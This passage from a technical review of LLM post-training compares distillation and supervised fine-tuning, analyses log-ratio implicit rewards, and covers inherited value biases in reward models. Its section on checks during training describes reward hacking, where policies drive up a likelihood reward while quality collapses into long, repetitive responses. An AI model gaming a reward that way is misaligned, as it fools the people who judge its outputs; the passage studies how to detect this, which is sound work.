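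The best-controlled evidence is in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* by Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026). They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher into a 1-billion-parameter student, separately varying the source of the training responses (student or teacher), the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. They ran each setting three times for 150 steps. The best average accuracy across three tasks was 72% with the student's own responses and 73% with the teacher's. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, scores on older abilities changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, they fell by 11 to 14 points with either source of responses.

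Accuracy depended more on the direction of the divergence. It was between 71% and 73% in every setting with the divergence from teacher to student, but ranged from 35% to 72% with the divergence from student to teacher, the usual choice for on-policy distillation. In the second case, using the student's own responses helped considerably. Using them also raised success rates by 10 to 15% with either divergence on a harder version of the arithmetic puzzle used in training, but this advantage did not reliably survive later reinforcement learning. With longer solutions, averaging 622 tokens, on-policy distillation had the highest mathematics score, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once.

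The source of the demonstrations also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used solutions by a large Qwen3 model to fine-tune a smaller Qwen3 model and a Gemma model. The Gemma model forgot on many more tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a test outside the training domain, the fine-tuned Qwen3 model beat its counterparts trained with reinforcement learning. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) likewise found mild SFT efficient, but aggressive SFT damaged unrelated abilities and even the target task. Hübotter and colleagues report a less controlled result against SFT, in which training on successful responses from their initial self-teacher led to less learning and more forgetting than on-policy self-distillation.

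None of this shows that the log-ratio reward prevents forgetting. Self-Rewarding PPO starts from $q$, so any forgetting caused by SFT has already happened. Its reward also encourages the policy to move further from $p$, whereas a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on that distance. In the three-response example from earlier, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.12. With anchor $q$ and β = 1, the optimal policy has a divergence of 0.48 from $p$. If forgetting follows the pattern in *RL's Razor*, fully optimising this reward should increase forgetting. Zhang and colleagues took very small steps, which may have kept the policy close enough to $q$ to avoid this.

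### What a fair comparison would need

The existing experiments each cover part of the question.

| Study | Methods compared | Demonstrations | Same prompts for each method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PPO on the log-ratio, SFT | 326,000, plus second stages | No, PPO had extra prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | DFT, SFT | 100,000, with scores during training | Yes |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | IQLearn, SFT | Several dataset sizes | Yes |
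| *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* | Learned reward, SFT | 10,000 | Same demonstrations, plus practice for the learned reward |
| *GRACE* | Learned reward, GAIL | 8 against 2,000 per task | Same tasks |
| Joshi and colleagues | Self-distillation, SFT | One set per task | Yes |
| Piskorz and colleagues | On-policy and off-policy distillation | A teacher supplies the targets | Yes |

To test whether the log-ratio reward reduces the number of demonstrations needed, researchers could train on nested subsets of one dataset, for example with 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 demonstrations. If the square-root law holds, each fourfold increase should halve the shortfall of SFT. At every size, they would run plain SFT, DFT and PPO on the log-ratio, computing a new reward from the SFT model trained on that subset. A reward computed from the full dataset would give the smaller runs information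 from demonstrations outside their subset.

PPO should run once with only the demonstrated prompts and once with additional ones. SFT needs to use the additional prompts too. The SFT model could write several responses to each one, and a further round of SFT could train on the best response, as scored by the log-ratio. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues for this kind of separation, because a comparison can otherwise mistake the effect of extra candidate responses for the effect of optimising a reward. If this version of SFT matches PPO, on-policy training isn't needed to get the benefit of the new prompts.

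Each method should get the same computing time, because the PPO stage takes many hours of generation. Faster methods can use that time to try more settings, at least some of which should combine a low learning rate with small batches. For all methods, researchers should choose between settings on a separate validation set, using new-task score and retention together, as Joshi and colleagues do. Each final setting needs at least three runs, ideally repeating the SFT stage as well as PPO, because a different random seed for SFT produces a different reward.

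The horizontal distance between the curves shows how many demonstrations a method saves. If SFT needs 64,000 demonstrations to reach a score that PPO reaches with 16,000, PPO saves 48,000, and a developer can compare their price with the cost of the extra computation. Zhang and colleagues report only a vertical gap for Mistral, of two or three points at a single dataset size, which can't be converted into a number of demonstrations without knowing the slope of the SFT curve.

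## When the reward stops tracking quality

The log-ratio between an SFT model and its base ranks responses by quality only if fine-tuning favoured good responses over bad ones. Even then, the score also reflects the style of the demonstrations, the base model's biases, and noise on text to which both models assign low probability. Training can raise the score by increasing any of these parts, and the reward curve looks the same in each case.

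### Style in the log-ratio

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions token by token. At most positions, both versions ranked the same token first. They differed mainly on stylistic tokens, such as transitional words and safety disclaimers, and the differences mattered more early in a response. These stylistic tokens probably account for much of the size of a log-ratio computed from such a pair.

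The pattern depends on how the model was trained. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to models trained on mathematics and reasoning. GRPO changed the base model's preferences much less than SFT did, and the tokens it changed involved calculation, keeping track of constraints and making decisions. This may be one reason log-ratios from pairs of models that differ by reinforcement learning have transferred skills so well. A log-ratio from an SFT run is likely to reflect style more than these do.

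### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", which psychologists group under *agency*. The Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships (*communion*), such as "love" and "friends". When the prompts asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

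To find the source, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between the underlying language models as a reward. Any model is optimal for its log-ratio with another, so they could ask which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain log-ratio was a poor guide, because its largest values came from junk tokens that neither model would ever output. They therefore weighted it by the average probability of the token under the two models:

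$$\frac{m^+ + m^-}{2}\, \log \frac{m^+}{m^-}$$

In the three-response example, response C has a log-ratio of 0.69 and the very rare response D has 4.6. With the weighting, C scores 0.21 and D scores 0.0002. Christian and colleagues tested the measure by fine-tuning a Gemma model to favour ten words related to authority. The weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

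"Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark, when $m^+$ was a 3-billion-parameter Llama and $m^-$ was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion). The gap mostly grew with model size.

The weighted score is better suited to diagnosis than to training. The probability of a whole response is so small that the weight would reduce the reward to almost zero, and $m^+$ would no longer be the optimal policy for the weighted score.

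Preference labels only slowly reduce the differences that reward models inherit from their base models. When Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. It took roughly 100,000 labelled pairs to bring the two families close together, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

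Much of this cancels when both models come from the same family. If $q$ and $p$ both give "Love" a probability of 0.5, its log-ratio is zero, so the reward neither encourages nor corrects the habit, and the policy keeps the habit it inherited from $q$. A reward based on one model's probabilities encourages such habits directly, and a log-ratio between models from different families includes every difference in their pretraining.

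### Implicit and explicit reward models

The way a log-ratio is computed can also make it generalise badly. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same preference labels and loss. The *explicit* kind computes a single number from the network's internal representation of the whole response. The *implicit* kind uses the log-ratio between the trained model and its starting point, as DPO does.

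They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three times each, on either chat preferences from UltraFeedback or mathematics. They tested the models on similar data, on responses with a changed surface form, and on other subjects. For the chat models, the surface changes were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. The table shows how often each kind ranked a pair correctly.

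| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Changed surface form | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Changed surface form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did much worse when only the wording or format changed, but after training on chat they were ten points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't know why. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had found implicit models consistently worse, including when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. That change of subject is smaller than the one from chat to mathematics, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

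Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how a training step affects other responses. An explicit reward depends on the model's internal representation of a response, so raising it for one response also raises it for others with similar representations, whatever their wording. An implicit reward depends on token probabilities, which sum to one at each position, so making "Yes" more likely takes probability from "Sure", although both mean the same. For a simplified case where responses are one token long and only the output layer is trained, they prove that an implicit reward model never ranks unseen tokens better than chance.

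In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues showed how severe this can be. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training must have pushed the rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

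They also challenge the idea that an implicit reward is less accurate because the model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. A lead of 3 points in log-ratio requires only a 20-fold increase in a correct answer's probability, such as from one in a billion to one in 50 million. They tested models on recognising routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Implicit reward models were right 99.3% of the time and explicit ones 98.0%, yet the implicit models never generated a correct route. This weakens the argument by Swamy and colleagues as an account of reward accuracy, but it doesn't refute their explanation of why reinforcement learning can produce better policies than direct training.

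### A log-ratio that never saw comparisons

Tokens compete for probability even without preference labels. Suppose the base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.3 and "No" 0.2, and the demonstration is "Yes". One small SFT step on the output layer changes the three log-probabilities in proportion to 0.38, −0.42 and −0.32. The log-ratio now ranks "No" above "Sure", because the more probable alternative loses more log-probability. Real fine-tuning also updates the rest of the network, which can learn that "Yes" and "Sure" have similar meanings, so this error is only a tendency.

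*Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well such a log-ratio works. It scored the response pairs in RewardBench using Mistral-7B as the base model, a public SFT version of it, and a further version trained with DPO. The last row shows a reward model trained on preference labels.

| Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
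| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| DPO over SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| Trained reward model | 96.6 | 60.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 | 80.4 |

The log-ratio between an SFT model and its base contains information about quality but almost none about safety. The reward that Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained on demonstrations had the same weakness, scoring 48.9% on safety.

The SFT-over-base reward carried too little information to improve another model by much. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct, used each reward to label preferred and rejected responses, and trained the model on these labels. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 23.3% with SFT over base, and to 39.9% with DPO over SFT. Adding written guidelines and examples, chosen by subject, to the prompts raised the SFT-over-base result to 27.5%. Llama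 3 8B Instruct may already have learned whatever separates the SFT model from its base. If so, this test is harsher than Self-Rewarding PPO, where the policy starts from the SFT model itself.

Across 221 pairs of models, the log-ratio was more accurate when the two models' scores differed more on ArenaHard, a benchmark of how well responses match human preferences. When the scores were nearly the same, accuracy was close to 50%. The relationship is loose, however. For example, replacing the SFT model with the weaker base model lowers the average in the table from 77.2 to 71.9.

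### Scoring unfinished responses

Training can determine the log-ratio of a complete response without determining how much each step contributes. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for log-ratios trained on whether the final answer is correct. If the total for a two-step solution should be 2, the steps can contribute 1 and 1, or −3 and 5, with the same training loss. Reinforcement learning then uses the individual contributions, which may reflect formatting more than correct reasoning.

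Their remedy trains the score of every *prefix*, the part of the response up to a given token. The score is the average log-ratio per token so far, multiplied by a constant. Training pushes the score above a margin if the full response ended with the right answer, and below the negative of that margin if it didn't. A prefix therefore gets a high score if responses that continue from it tend to succeed. A token's contribution is the change it makes to the running total of the log-ratio.

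Gao and colleagues measured how well each reward locates the first error in a solution (as an F1 score) and how accurate the answers are when the reward is used to select the best of 4, 16 or 64 responses. One of the rewards they compared, the endogenous reward, needs no labels.

| Reward | Locating errors, 0.6B | Selecting, 0.6B | Locating errors, 8B | Selecting, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | 30.6 | 21.2 | 30.8 | 40.5 |
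| DPO log-ratio | 27.8 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 46.7 |
| Log-ratio trained on final answers | 25.4 | 25.1 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Log-ratio trained on prefixes | 39.1 | 28.1 | 45.6 | 46.8 |

The remedy helps most with locating errors, where the solutions are formatted differently from the training data. In reinforcement learning with the smaller Qwen3 model, GRPO with a reward for correct answers averaged 14.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding the older log-ratio, trained on final answers, lowered this to 13.3%, while adding the one trained on prefixes raised it to 16.3%.

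The coherent reward has a related problem. SFT trains the probability of every token, so the contributions aren't arbitrary in the same way, but it doesn't make the running total predict whether a response will end well. An opening in the demonstrators' style can get a high score before the answer has begun. Gao and colleagues' remedy needs answers that a program can check, so it doesn't extend to open-ended text.

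### The base model and the quality of fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues observed that the coherent reward generalises poorly across prompts when the base model is small, such as Phi-2. They also warn that poor demonstrations or overfitting during SFT can make the reward less reliable on new prompts. They give no figures for either effect. The reward can probably still work with a small model, since Sun and van der Schaar's classifier, which approximates the same log-ratio, selected helpful responses well with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

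Together with the results of Xu and colleagues, this implies a trade-off in how long to run SFT. After a very short run, $q$ barely differs from $p$ and the log-ratio is mostly noise. Log-ratios are large after a very long run, but more of their size comes from memorised wording. The best length for the reward may also differ from the best length for the SFT model's benchmark scores, and nobody has measured how the accuracy of the coherent reward changes during SFT.

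### Checks during training

A developer can plot the reward against accuracy on held-out problems to see whether quality falls as the reward rises. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) found this pattern when it added a bonus for responses that were likely under a reference model, if they passed an automatic check. The average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while a score for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

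Even if accuracy rises with the reward, the reward may not be the cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies how models can improve even with random rewards. Two checkpoints trained on the same responses and the same random rewards came out differently, so the starting model matters too. A run with the rewards shuffled among responses would show how much of a gain is unrelated to the reward. Held-out accuracy also doesn't measure qualities without a correct answer, such as tact.

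Response length is easy to record. In the likelihood experiment, it grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while the share of distinct token pairs fell from 0.71 before training to 0.18, a clear sign of repetition. But length can't be used to detect a false answer that is as long as the true one, and some rewards based on confidence fail by making responses shorter. Longer responses can also be better, so growth doesn't prove failure, but it is a reason to read samples.

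A small set of pairs labelled by people, used only for evaluation, can test how well the reward ranks responses. At the prices the Skywork team paid, 200 pairs would cost at most 140 dollars. At 67% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 6.5 points, which is small enough to tell a useful reward from guessing but too large to compare two similar rewards. An average can also hide a failure in one area, as it does for safety in the results of Xu and colleagues. A larger problem is that fixed pairs don't resemble what the policy writes later in training. Labelling some new pairs from each checkpoint would help, as would paraphrasing the existing pairs to check whether the reward still ranks them the same way.

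The KL divergence from the anchor measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the move was good. A small divergence can also come with a large increase in reward. If a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that had a one in a million chance under the anchor, the divergence is only 0.08. If the reward for that response is 1,000 points too high, the average reward rises by 10, although 99% of responses are as good as before.

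*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are more common than in any exponential distribution, some policies reach arbitrarily high rewards despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The exact log-ratio can't have such a tail when $p$ is the anchor. The average of $q/p$ over responses from $p$ is 1, so responses with a reward above $t$ have a combined probability of at most $e^{-t}$ under $p$. When $q$ is the anchor, which is the more common choice, no equally general bound holds and the rare-response problem is worst.

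### Whose judgement the reward carries

When annotators compare a model's responses, the reward reflects their opinion of text the model wrote. The log-ratio instead reflects the judgement of the people or models that wrote the demonstrations, and of whoever selected them. Its value on new prompts depends on how the base model generalises from those demonstrations, so training can make a response more likely even though nobody has looked at one like it.

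The best argument for relying on demonstrations is that they already determine much of what a model expresses. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on topics such as immigration through both stages of training. Its two SFT datasets were WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, which is synthetic. Among sampled responses to related questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. SFT on WildChat raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca raised the model's share of supportive answers by 15 points.

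Preference training on two standard datasets then changed these stances less. The preferred and rejected responses mostly took the same position and differed in length, tone or style. If preference labels contain so little information about values, a developer loses little by doing without them. Support on climate change still rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO, so Bhatia and colleagues somewhat understate the changes when they call them minimal.

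The log-ratio can't correct a stance that came from the demonstrations, because it rewards whatever SFT made more likely. Comparisons can correct one if someone designs them to. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose responses took opposite positions, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. To see what the log-ratio does instead, suppose that SFT raises the share of neutral answers from 40% to 78%. If we treat neutral and non-neutral answers as two responses, the optimal policy with the SFT model $q$ as its anchor and β = 1 is neutral 95% of the time, even though nobody chose to increase neutrality further.

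Demonstrations also rarely show what to avoid, because an expert who writes a good answer doesn't list the bad ones. A dataset with few refusals gives the log-ratio little basis for judging when to refuse, which is consistent with the near-chance accuracy on safety in both tests. Some demonstrations also come from language models. GPT-3.5 wrote the WildChat answers, and GPT-4 wrote some of the demonstrations that Zhang and colleagues used, so the preferences of the annotators who shaped those models indirectly affect the reward.

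Relying on demonstrations alone is easiest to justify where a later check can catch mistakes, as in mathematics or programming. For refusals and contested questions, someone should compare the trained model's responses with the SFT model's before release, even if the comparisons are never used in the reward.
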